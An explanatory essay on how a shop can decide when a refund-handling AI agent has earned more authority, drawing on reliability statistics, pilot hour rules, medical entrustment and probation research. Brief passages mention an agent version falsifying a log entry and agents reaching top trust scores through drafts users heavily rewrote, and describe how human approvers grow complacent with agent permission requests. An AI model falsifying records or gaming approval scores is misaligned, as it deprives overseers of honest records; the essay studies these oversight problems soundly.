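The shop can also produce evidence by running logged complaints through the new version without issuing any payments. Staff then need to examine only the cases where the two versions disagree. If the versions rarely disagree and the new one is better in most of those cases, a weight well above one tenth may be reasonable. However, the shop cannot learn from a stored complaint how the customer would have answered a different reply. The discount should not automatically apply to misconduct. If the old version falsified a log entry, the shop should count that in full until the developer shows that the update removed the cause.

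### Records tied to an agent's identity

Several proposals would attach the record to an identity that security software can check. The most detailed is a newer version of the Internet-Draft on agents whose credentials ignore their record, which the IETF has not endorsed. Sato (2026), in *Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems*, scores each agent from 0 to 1 on five measures:

- whether its stated confidence matches the outcomes
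- whether it asks for help at the right moments
- whether it reaches its goals
- whether it avoids actions that it must later undo
- whether it adapts after a refusal

The scores come only from a signed log that the agent cannot edit. A new agent starts at 0.5. The system may recommend more authority after at least 20 sessions, if all five scores are high enough, none is falling and the last 30 days contain no serious negative event. A human must approve any increase, but an organization can let reductions happen automatically.

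Scores fade without fresh evidence. The score for asking for help has a half-life of 45 days, so an agent that earned 0.9 and then sat idle for that long would fall at least halfway back to 0.5, to 0.7 or lower. The draft's rules on low scores conflict. One prevents any score from rising without new evidence, while another lets a score below 0.5 drift back up. The first rule is safer, since an agent should not be able to repair a bad record by doing nothing.

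This fading depends on idle time, so it gives little protection against model updates. If the vendor replaces the model during a busy week, the score stays high until enough new sessions go wrong. Schachter's rule for model changes would cover this case.

Other proposals would let an agent keep its record when it moves between organizations. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, would have a governance platform assign each agent to a trust tier, with a score carried alongside its identity. *Governing the Agent-to-Agent Economy of Trust via Progressive Decentralization* (2025) suggests digital tokens bound to a single agent, with a reputation that decays and automatic penalties for misconduct. Any such system has to deal with vendors who abandon an identity to escape its bad record. Under Sato's defaults, an agent with a score of 0.3 would raise it to 0.5 by registering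 again as a newcomer.

A safer design than giving every new configuration its own identity is to keep one lasting identity for the company that answers for the agent, and to label every entry with the version and setup that produced it. Separate identities would also make updates visible, but they would let the vendor start a new record with each edit. Under the safer design, when the label changes, earlier cases handled without failure count for less, while serious failures stay on the company's record.

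## Deciding how many clean cases are enough

Once the shop has settled which cases belong to its agent's record, it can calculate how many clean cases, meaning cases without a failure, it needs. Suppose it wants the failure rate, the share of cases in which the agent fails, to be below 1 in 1,000. A hundred clean cases are very weak evidence of this, because an agent that fails in 1 of every 1,000 cases on average will still get through its first hundred without a failure about nine times out of ten.

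### Three divided by the failure rate

If the agent fails each case with probability p, and no case influences another, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. The shop makes n large enough that an agent at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the smallest sufficient number is:

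n ≈ 3 / p

About 3,000 clean cases are enough to show with 95% confidence that an agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 are enough to show that it is below 1 in 10,000.

Here, "95% confidence" means an agent that is too unreliable would pass the test at most 5% of the time. An agent that has passed does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being reliable. If the shop tried 100 agents that were all slightly too unreliable, about five would pass, and all five would be unfit for promotion.

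Good agents can also fail the test. An agent that fails once in 2,000 cases fails half as often as the shop allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases cleanly. To pass 95% of the time, an agent would need a failure rate of about 1 in 60,000.

The shop can allow some failures if it collects more cases. If it allows one failure, the condition becomes (1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) ≤ 0.05, and the 3 in the short formula rises to about 4.7.

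| Failures observed | Cases needed for a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Cases needed for a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,000 |

The shop should choose a row before the probation starts. Suppose it plans for 3,000 clean cases, sees one failure and then extends the trial to 4,700. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases would pass this two-stage test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it gets a second chance.

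### Estimates that include their own uncertainty

A Bayesian calculation gives the probability that the agent is reliable, but it needs a starting belief. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which describes beliefs about a success rate with two numbers. Under Beta(1,1), every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Each clean case adds 1 to the first number, and each failure adds 1 to the second. The average estimate of the success rate is the first number divided by the sum of both.

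Beta(9,1) and Beta(90,10) both have an average of 90%. The first follows from 8 clean cases and no failures, and the second from 89 clean cases and 9 failures. The chance that the true success rate is below 80% is 13% under Beta(9,1) and 0.3% under Beta(90,10).

Schachter, who scores his own agents with Beta distributions, therefore tracks uncertainty separately, as 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases. His system lets an agent act without asking if its score is at least 0.85 and its uncertainty is at most 0.15. Twelve approvals in a row meet both conditions, but an agent that fails 22% of the time would get 12 in a row 5% of the time. A further check on the stakes can hold back an action, but these thresholds are far too lenient for payments.

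Starting from Beta(1,1), the chance that the next m cases will be clean after n clean ones is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

When m equals n, this probability is almost exactly one half. After 3,000 clean refunds, the shop has about an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean too, and it can be 95% sure of only the next 158. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the same even chance for software that runs continuously. After one clean month, the chance of a clean year at the same volume is only about 8%.

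This is consistent with the 95% confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. An agent that fails on average once in 2,000 cases meets that target but will probably fail at least once in its next 3,000.

### Failures too rare to rule out by testing

A busy shop can collect 30,000 refunds, but nobody can collect enough cases to rule out very rare disasters. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers who ran 10,000 copies continuously would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

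Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. A refund agent partly fits, since a thousand copies can work through stored complaints overnight. But somebody still has to decide whether each answer was right. If that takes two minutes, checking 30,000 refunds requires 1,000 hours of staff time. Checking three million, enough to support a failure rate of 1 in a million, would take one person more than 50 years.

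The best-known example is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), which starts from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

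Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so roughly 4 million miles without an injury would answer the same question about injuries. A shop can likewise count near misses, such as oversized refunds that its payment software blocked, but it then has to show that near misses and expensive failures rise and fall together.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini (2025) defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. He points out that they use mileage as the only evidence and assume that neither the car nor its use changes. Anyone who wants to claim more from fewer miles therefore needs other evidence.

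Littlewood and Strigini are pessimistic about finding prior evidence strong enough to make up for limited testing. If testers have 1,000 hours and want to show a median time to failure of a million hours, they must practically believe in that figure before they start. A developer's past successes are too few to justify such a belief. By Laplace's rule of succession, ten successful products out of ten leave a 1 in 12 chance that the next one falls short.

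Fixing faults as they appear also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold.

### Conservative use of earlier evidence

The shop usually knows something about its agent before probation, for instance from the vendor's tests. A full Bayesian calculation would require a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify that much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) started a line of work, called conservative Bayesian inference, that requires less. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the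 failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000", and draws the least favorable conclusion consistent with that statement.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked this out for cars. Let g be the confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than a goal e. After n clean cases, the lowest justifiable confidence that the rate is below a less demanding limit p is:

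g(1 − e)^n / [g(1 − e)^n + (1 − g)(1 − p)^n]

The worst case is an agent that either barely meets the goal or barely misses the limit, because these are the hardest to tell apart. Suppose the shop starts out 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 and wants to be 95% confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. It needs about 8,300 clean cases instead of 30,000. If it starts out only 10% confident, it needs about 57,000. Zhao and colleagues apply a goal of cars 100 times safer than human drivers to Kalra and Paddock's question, and get 69 million miles with 90% starting confidence and 476 million with 10%.

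When there are failures, the advantage shifts to the classical method. In an example with 43 deaths and a target 20% better than human drivers, the classical method requires 5 billion miles, while the conservative one requires 79 billion.

Much therefore depends on whether the 90% is justified. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments proved badly wrong. Zhao and his co-authors would base the figure on what fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe. Few organizations have such records for AI agents, so an organization that claims 90% today is mostly guessing.

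### Confidence for the next stage only

A shop that will review its decision next month needs to know whether the agent will probably do well until then, not its failure rate for all time. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) analyzes this kind of staged deployment, in which limited confidence justifies a small trial and a clean trial justifies a larger one.

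They start with the probability that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap, and make the least favorable assumption about everything else. From this they calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation that will stay free of mishaps with a chosen probability. The horizon is a multiple of the clean operation so far. The table applies their results to 3,000 clean refunds and 95% confidence.

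| Initial probability that no fault exists | Further cases covered at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 7% | 120 |
| 50% | 600 |
| 82% | 3,000 |
| 92% | 15,000 |
| just under 95% | 300,000 |

The trial raises confidence over a moderate horizon, from 82% to 95% for the next 3,000 cases, but nearly all the confidence over very long horizons was there before the trial began.

The horizon also covers less calendar time if the agent gets more work. If a pilot handles 100 refunds a day for 30 days, a horizon of 15,000 cases lasts 150 days at that volume but only 15 days at 1,000 a day. Bishop and his co-authors give the example of five vehicles that run for two years before the operator starts adding ten a month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If the operator adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months.

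Aircraft certification can follow similar logic. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), a new aircraft type at first needs only enough confidence to cover perhaps six months of operation with a small fleet. Experience from those months then supports confidence in the next six, with a larger fleet.

The method suits AI agents less well than the table suggests. Bishop and colleagues doubt that complex systems based on machine learning are ever free of faults. They consider the method more promising for simple safety monitors, which might include a shop's spending cap. For the agent itself, the shop could start with the probability that its failure rate is too low to matter during the next stage. For example, at a failure rate of 1 in a million, the risk of any failure in 3,000 cases is only 0.3%. A single mishap also destroys all the confidence gained, which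 Bishop and colleagues consider reasonable early on, when an acceptable system should have no mishaps.

The method also covers only more of the same work, so clean $50 refunds can justify more $50 refunds but not a $500 limit.

### When the cases are not what they seem

Zhao and colleagues calculated how many more clean miles a car needs when its surroundings change. In their example, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city, enough to meet the target there, and its maker wants to use it in another. The car needs about 19 million further clean miles in the second city if the maker is 99% confident that this city is no more dangerous for the car than the first, and about 170 million if the maker is only 80% confident.

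Adding more old cases eventually stops helping. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 clean scenarios in a new setting. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raises confidence from 84% to 90%, where it levels off. The shop should therefore have staff check a substantial number of the agent's decisions on larger refunds before it raises the limit to $500.

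Cases that closely resemble each other also provide less evidence than independent ones. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that AI agents create while working, contains many cases based on the same 76 tasks. It calculates margins of error by resampling whole tasks, because cases that share a task are not independent. If the shop's 3,000 refunds consist of 300 groups of ten nearly identical complaints, the shop may have only 300 independent tests, which would support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

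When test outcomes may not be independent, a long clean record can lower confidence in the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes an assessor who suspects that the outcomes are linked. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor increasingly suspects that the tests are too easy or that failures go unnoticed, and confidence eventually falls. If the software might be free of faults, confidence rises instead, but only up to a ceiling. Someone who starts with 70% confidence that the software is faultless and a 10% suspicion that outcomes are linked cannot get above about 87%. A few failures may help in such cases, because they rule out the possibility that every test would have come out clean regardless.

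Reviewers must also score each case correctly. If they notice only half of the failures, the shop needs twice as many clean cases. Schachter found that his agents reached the highest level by producing drafts that users largely rewrote before approving. He now counts an unedited approval as a full success, an approval with 16–40% of the text changed as 0.3 of a success, and one with more than 70% changed as half a failure.

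### Letting the cost of a mistake set the length

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be excellent or unacceptable, depending on what a failure costs. Ten failures a year cost the shop $500 at $50 each, but $500,000 at $50,000 each. The shop should therefore decide how much it can afford to lose per case and divide that by the cost of one mistake to get the failure rate it can accept. If it accepts an average loss of five cents per case, the zero-failure formula gives these probations:

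| Cost of one mistake | Acceptable failure rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| $500 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $50,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |

These probations are cautious because they protect the shop against having misjudged the agent. A shop that wants only to minimize its average costs can stop checking sooner. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, the expected failure rate after n clean cases is 1 / (n + 2). If a check costs $1 and always catches the mistake, checking costs more than it saves on average after about 50 clean cases when a mistake costs $50, and after about 50,000 when a mistake costs $50,000. Minimizing average costs is reasonable when the shop can easily absorb the losses, but not when one mistake could bankrupt it, because it might not survive to benefit from the lower average.

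Schachter's system uses the stakes as a multiplier in each decision, but the amount of money can at most double them. An invoice for 1,000 times the usual sum therefore gets hardly more protection than one for twice as much as usual. The formula should use the actual amount.

The cost of a mistake should also include repetitions. If the agent misreads a rule and issues 1,000 wrong $50 refunds before anyone notices, the mistake costs $50,000, and the agent needs 3 million clean cases rather than 3,000. If the payment software stops all refunds once they reach $2,000 in a day, and staff find the error by the next morning, the loss is at most $2,000 and the agent needs 120,000 clean cases. For dangerous machinery, Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommend designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidance of the time, under which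 engineers could never assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

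## Counting hours or testing skill: the 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

A shop that knows how many clean cases it needs could write that number into its promotion rule. The US Congress did something similar for airline pilots in 2010. Since 2013, a new first officer, the second pilot in an airliner's cockpit, has generally needed 1,500 hours of flying experience. Researchers have compared thousands of pilots' hours with their results in airline training, so there is good evidence on what such a count achieves.

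### The crash and the law

On February 12, 2009, the crew of Colgan Air Flight 3407 didn't notice that their plane was losing speed as it approached Buffalo, New York. When a device warned them that the wings were about to lose lift, they reacted wrongly, and the plane crashed into a house. All 49 people aboard and one on the ground died, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *Loss of Control on Approach, Colgan Air, Inc.*

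Congress responded with a law that required every airline pilot to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which takes at least 1,500 flight hours. Captains already needed one, but most first officers needed only a commercial certificate, which takes 250 hours. The FAA's final rule, *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), allows lower minimums for some first officers: 750 hours for military pilots, 1,000 for those with a bachelor's degree in aviation, and 1,250 for those with a two-year aviation degree. Congress had allowed reductions for coursework only where the courses would improve safety more than the flight hours they replaced. The rule also added a course with 30 hours in the classroom and 10 in simulators.

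Both Colgan pilots would have met the new minimum. The captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer had 2,244, according to Aero Corner's *Colgan Air Flight 3407*. The captain's test results were a clearer warning. He had failed four flight tests, known as check rides, according to Trescott's *Flight 3407 Crash Info*. He disclosed only one failure when he applied, and Colgan did not obtain his full federal record.

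Supporters of the rule can point out that it would have stopped Colgan from hiring the captain in 2005, when he had 625 hours. But he could have applied again after reaching 1,500 hours, with the same failed tests on his record.

### Flight hours and results in airline training

The main evidence comes from the Pilot Source Studies, in which university researchers used the records of newly hired pilots at US regional airlines to see who completed the airline's training and who needed extra sessions. The pilots with the best results were usually not those with the most hours.

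| Pilots hired | Pilots studied | Flight hours with the best training results |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 2,156 | 501–1,000 |
| 2005–2011, at other airlines | 4,024 | 1,001–1,500 |
| 2013–2015 | 6,734 | 1,500 or fewer |
| 2015–2018 | 9,776 | 1,500 or fewer |

AOPA's *So you want to be an airline pilot?* reports that in the first study, 3.4% of pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours failed to complete training, compared with 4.4% of those with fewer than 500 hours and 7.9% of those with more than 1,500. The second study partly contradicted the first, because pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed more extra training than others.

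*Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2017) compared pilots hired before and after the law. Average experience rose from 1,597 hours to 3,071, but training results got worse. Extra training sessions per pilot rose from 0.52 to 1.20, and the share who completed training fell from 93% to 84%. A later report in the series puts completion after the law at 89%, so the fall may have been smaller.

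The law may not have caused this decline. Airlines were hiring quickly, their training programs were getting longer, and the new pilots included more people changing careers and fewer with aviation degrees. Flight hours and whether a pilot had an accredited flight degree together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in extra training among individual pilots.

In the latest round, *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020), 96% of pilots with 750 to 999 hours completed training, as did 94% of those with 1,000 to 1,500, compared with 89% overall. After simulator training, new first officers fly with passengers under the supervision of a senior captain. Total flight hours made no detectable difference to how much of this supervision a pilot needed. The supervision lasted longer for pilots who had failed more check rides, the kind of record Colgan had neglected to look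 up.

These results don't show that flying more makes pilots worse. After 2013, almost the only way to join an airline with fewer than 1,500 hours was through the military or an approved degree, so the low-hour pilots had also had more structured training. Many high-hour pilots were older and had been out of college for decades. The training completion rate was 95% among pilots hired within five years of graduating and 56% among those hired 31 to 35 years after. Flight hours were self-reported, and the sponsors included regional airlines and their trade association, which has lobbied against the rule. The studies measure success in training, not how safely pilots fly afterward.

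### Accidents before and after the rule

The FAA identified 58 accidents from 2001 to 2010, with 99 deaths, that its whole package of new requirements could have prevented. But in its cost-benefit analysis, it credited the safety gains to the new course and to training on the specific aircraft, which would cost $313 million and bring benefits of $577 million. It estimated that the certificate, with its 1,500-hour requirement, would cost $6.4 billion, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" for it.

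The pilots' union ALPA, by contrast, concludes that the rule saved lives. Writing for the union in *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, Perkinson (2026) counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the law and reports that the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024.

The improvement is real, but the 1,500-hour requirement does not explain its timing well. The requirement took effect in August 2013. US passenger airlines had no fatal crash in the four and a half years between the Colgan accident and that date, even though they could still hire first officers with 250 hours. The same law also brought better pilot records, stricter limits on working hours and training in recovering from a loss of control, so it is impossible to tell from the accident figures how much each change contributed.

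In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. The collision is poor evidence against the rule, because the known problems were unrelated to it. *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that a helicopter route crossed a runway approach without ensuring enough separation between aircraft.

Europe lets pilots fly airliners with far fewer hours. A graduate of a full-time European course can become a first officer with about 200 hours. Another route, the multi-crew pilot license, requires 240 hours, many of them in simulators, and trains pilots from the start to work as part of an airline crew. European pilots need 1,500 hours to become captains. A large airline industry can therefore operate without the American minimum for first officers, but the comparison doesn't show which system is safer, since fatal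 crashes are rare on both continents and European schools and airlines often select their students before training starts.

### What the hours contain

Supporters argue that pilots should gain experience before they carry airline passengers. A pilot who has diverted around a storm alone has practiced judgment that is hard to teach in a classroom. The full certificate also requires varied experience, with at least 500 hours of cross-country flying, 250 in command of the aircraft, 100 at night and 75 on instruments.

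Critics reply that pilots can fill most of the remaining hours with easy flying. Many work as flight instructors, repeating the same exercises in small planes. Pilots hired before the law had instructed for an average of 689 hours, and those hired after it for 940. Among those hired after the law, pilots who needed extra training had instructed for longer on average (1,025 hours) than pilots who needed none (908). Instructing has some value, since qualified instructors were somewhat more likely than average to complete training in the latest study, but beyond some point more of it seems to add little.

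A minimum number of hours also lets weak candidates through. An American Eagle manager told the Flight Safety Foundation that the airline was seeing many applicants who had 1,500 hours but had failed numerous check rides and not disclosed them.

The two sides also disagree about the supply of pilots. Regional airlines blame the rule for a shortage that has left small cities without flights, while ALPA blames low pay. In 2022, Republic Airways asked the FAA to let graduates of its own academy start with 750 hours, and the FAA refused. An hours requirement that is hard to meet also gives companies a reason to reclassify the work. In 2025, SkyWest won approval for a subsidiary that flies 30-seat jets under commuter rules, outside the 1,500-hour requirement.

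Cowley (2026) reports in *What Is The 1500-Hour Rule For Pilots?* that the rule was still in force in July 2026. Bryan Bedford, who ran Republic when it asked for the exemption, now heads the FAA. At his confirmation hearing in June 2025, he declined to commit to keeping the rule, but that December he told senators that he supported it in combination with structured training.

An April 2026 industry report on reforming pilot schools could reopen the question of whether to count hours or test skill. AOPA's *Industry recommendations for Part 141 overhaul released* quotes a flight-school association's warning that the proposals could let some schools' graduates join airlines with fewer hours than even the reduced minimums. The association also objects to letting more schools examine their own students. The FAA's *Notice of Request for Comment on the Part 141 Modernization Industry Recommendations*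 (2026) describes the report as an industry proposal and not part of a rulemaking.

### Experience as a predictor in other jobs

Experience also predicts little outside aviation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Criterion-Related Validity of Prehire Work Experience* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) combined 81 samples of workers. Experience from earlier jobs correlated at only 0.06 with performance in the new job and 0.11 with results in training. A correlation of 0.06 accounts for less than 0.4% of the variation in workers' performance.

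Selection may hide part of the effect of experience. An employer who hires someone with little experience usually does so for the person's other strengths, and applicants with too little experience never enter the data. Most employers also measure experience crudely, by counting years or jobs, so they learn little about what someone did or how well.

For the shop, the closest equivalent is a vendor's statement that its refund agent has handled ten million cases for other companies. The shop should give that number very little weight unless it knows what the cases were and how many went wrong.

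The shop's log is better evidence than flight hours, because each clean case records a success, whereas an hour counts whether the pilot flew well or badly. But clean cases, like flight hours, are easy to verify and also easy to accumulate through routine work. An agent that needs 30,000 clean cases can collect them all from customers whose parcels never arrived. Just as pilots need minimum night and instrument hours, the shop can require, say, 1,000 disputes over damaged goods and 500 complaints that staff suspected were fraudulent.

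### Promotion by activity in medical training

Medicine has developed a method that relies more on observed skill. Ten Cate (2005), in *Entrustability of Professional Activities and Competency-Based Training*, proposed dividing a doctor's work into what medical educators now call entrustable professional activities. These are tasks, such as caring for a patient with a hernia, that a supervisor can hand over once the trainee has shown they can do them unsupervised. Supervisors decide on each activity separately, so a trainee may treat hernias alone while still needing a senior surgeon in the room for bowel operations.

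The usual scale has five levels, which translate fairly directly to the refund agent.

| Medical trainee | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Observes only | Drafts decisions that nobody carries out |
| Acts with a supervisor in the room | Staff approve each refund before payment |
| Acts with a supervisor quickly available | Agent pays, and staff check every case the same day |
| Acts without supervision | Agent pays, and staff check a sample |
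| Supervises others | Agent reviews the decisions of other agents |

Under this system, the shop would set the agent's authority separately for each type of task, rather than give it a general $500 limit. It might let the agent refund undelivered parcels up to $500 with only sample checks, while staff still approved each refund for damaged goods. The agent would start again at the first level for closing accounts, however many refunds it had handled.

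Supervisors base these decisions on direct observation, simulations, reports from colleagues and conversations about cases. In the conversations, they ask what the trainee would have done if the case had been different, for instance if the patient had been taking blood thinners. With an AI agent, the shop can run the changed case instead of asking about it. It can take a complaint that the agent handled well, add a forged receipt or a customer who has made five claims this month, and see whether the decision changes as it should. Such variants test skill better than routine refunds do, but estimating a failure rate still requires a large random sample.

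*Point-of-Care Assessment of Medical Trainee Competence for Independent Clinical Work* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, 2008) found that supervisors considered four things when deciding how much independence to give a trainee: knowledge and skill, awareness of one's own limits, truthfulness and conscientiousness. A trainee who knows when to call for help can safely have more freedom than an equally skilled one who does not. The refund agent's referrals to staff are evidence that it, too, asks for help when it should.

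Medicine still counts procedures. The American Board of Surgery requires 850 operations from trainees in general surgery, and in 2023 it added assessments of 18 entrustable activities. The combination makes sense because the minimum protects against a supervisor who is impressed too soon, while the assessments catch a trainee who has done 850 operations without becoming good at them. But most research on entrustment examines how supervisors rate trainees, not how the trainees' patients fare years later, so entrustment's advantage over counting is plausible but not well established.

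Assessments of skill also depend on who carries them out. A hospital short of staff may be tempted to declare a trainee ready too early, and an airline that needs pilots has the same reason to be lenient with graduates of its own academy. A logbook is a crude measure of skill, but an examiner in a hurry can't count 750 hours as 1,500. If the vendor of the refund agent designs the difficult cases, runs them and marks the answers, the shop may be better off with a simple count from its own log.

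## Making sure the supervisors really check

The shop's log records a failure only if somebody notices it. When a clerk approves 3,000 of the refund agent's decisions without changing one, either the agent has made very few mistakes or the clerk has stopped reading, and the log looks the same in both cases. Employers had the same problem with probation long before AI agents existed.

### A probation that almost everyone passes

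Most new US federal employees serve a year's probation, during which their agency can dismiss them with little more than written notice. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals and studies the civil service, has repeatedly found that agencies rarely use this power. According to MSPB's *The Probationary Period* (2005), agencies removed only 1.6% of employees in their first year of service.

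The supervisors' own answers suggest that careful hiring does not explain such a low figure. In MSPB's survey, 43% had seen poor performance from at least one probationer in the previous three years, and 36% had seen poor conduct. Of the supervisors who would not have hired their current probationer again (a few dozen at most), 52% still expected to keep the person. Ignorance of the rules is an unlikely explanation, since more than 95% of the supervisors surveyed knew that the appointment was not yet final.

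New federal supervisors serve a separate probation, and even fewer fail it. MSPB's *Improving Federal Leadership Through Better Probationary Practices* (2019) counts 192 failures among 28,467 new supervisors in 2016, or about 7 in 1,000. MSPB's *Supervisory Probationary Period* cites studies of other organizations in which 20% or more of new leaders failed. If 20% of new federal supervisors were also unsuitable, probation removed only about one in 30 of the unsuitable ones. This comparison is rough, because the studies may define failure differently and some weak supervisors resign before anyone acts.

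In 2009, MSPB also surveyed officials who had handled serious disciplinary cases. *Issues of Merit* (2015) reports that, of those who had known the employee during probation, 56% agreed that the person had looked like a good employee then. MSPB stresses how low this figure is and concludes that agencies could have avoided some of these cases by acting on what they saw during probation. Hindsight may have influenced the answers, since an official who is disciplining someone may remember that person's first year as worse than it was.

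When MSPB asked 22 agencies what stood in the way, only two said probation was too short. Eight said supervisors were uncomfortable taking action, and eight said they had no other job for a supervisor who failed. In the 2005 survey, some supervisors said that if they dismissed someone, they would lose that person's position and have nobody to do the work.

The shop can easily create the same pressure. If demoting the agent sends 200 refunds a day back to the clerks who review it, those clerks add to their own workload by finding failures. The shop should arrange cover for that work before probation starts.

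### Employment that ends unless somebody signs

Until 2025, federal probationers who reached the end of their probationary year became permanent employees even if nobody had decided to keep them. Only 5% of the supervisors in the 2005 survey preferred this system, while 69% thought they should have to certify that the person's work and conduct were acceptable. MSPB recommended that employment end automatically unless the supervisor certified this.

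President Trump adopted the recommendation in April 2025 with an executive order, *Strengthening Probationary Periods in the Federal Service* (2025). A probationer's job now ends on the last day of probation unless the agency certifies in writing, within the final 30 days, that keeping the person advances the public interest. Where practicable, an official must meet with the employee at least 60 days before probation ends. An employee therefore loses the job if the agency misses the certification deadline, as official answers published by FEDweek confirm. The agency head can ask for reinstatement if the cause was an administrative error.

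The order does not cover people who are on probation only because they are first-time supervisors, so it leaves out many people in the group where 7 in 1,000 failed. It also can't ensure that the official who signs a certificate has looked at the employee's work. The government's personnel office gave agencies a sample certificate, which an official can fill in for 50 people in an afternoon. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works to improve government, objected to a later proposal to restrict dismissed probationers' appeals. It argued that probation depends on good management rather than fewer safeguards, and warned of politicized dismissals.

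### Approving an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default replacement for most of these requests on most of its paid plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of the requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude submitted for approval, which suggests that they checked some requests more carefully than others.

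A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout.

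Anthropic was justifying a product change, and it benefits if customers let the agent work for longer without stopping. The testers had no code of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects, but they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 requests, because people who click quickly get there sooner. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but these factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 13.6% and 89%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

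Psychologists call this automation complacency. People who monitor a machine that is nearly always right gradually stop looking for its errors. This is partly sensible, because a careful check of a reliable agent usually finds nothing. Gomes and McPeak, who work on the competing programming tool Cursor, also write that people stop reading carefully after enough requests, though they too were introducing an automated reviewer. Complacency can make the agent's record less informative to the shop as it gets longer. When an agent makes fewer errors, its reviewers pay less attention and are more likely to miss the errors that remain.

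Fewer individual approvals do not always mean less supervision. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose steadily with experience. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work, intervening when something looks wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, describing the increase in interruptions as small in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

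Neither figure shows how many errors the users caught, and experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Still, the study affects how the shop should read its log. If a clerk has switched on automatic approval, the shop can judge what the clerk thought of the work only from interruptions and later reversals, not from a lack of rejections.

### When the agent is called an employee

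The label on the work can also affect how carefully people check it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. All the managers got the same documents, but some were told that an AI tool had drafted them, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

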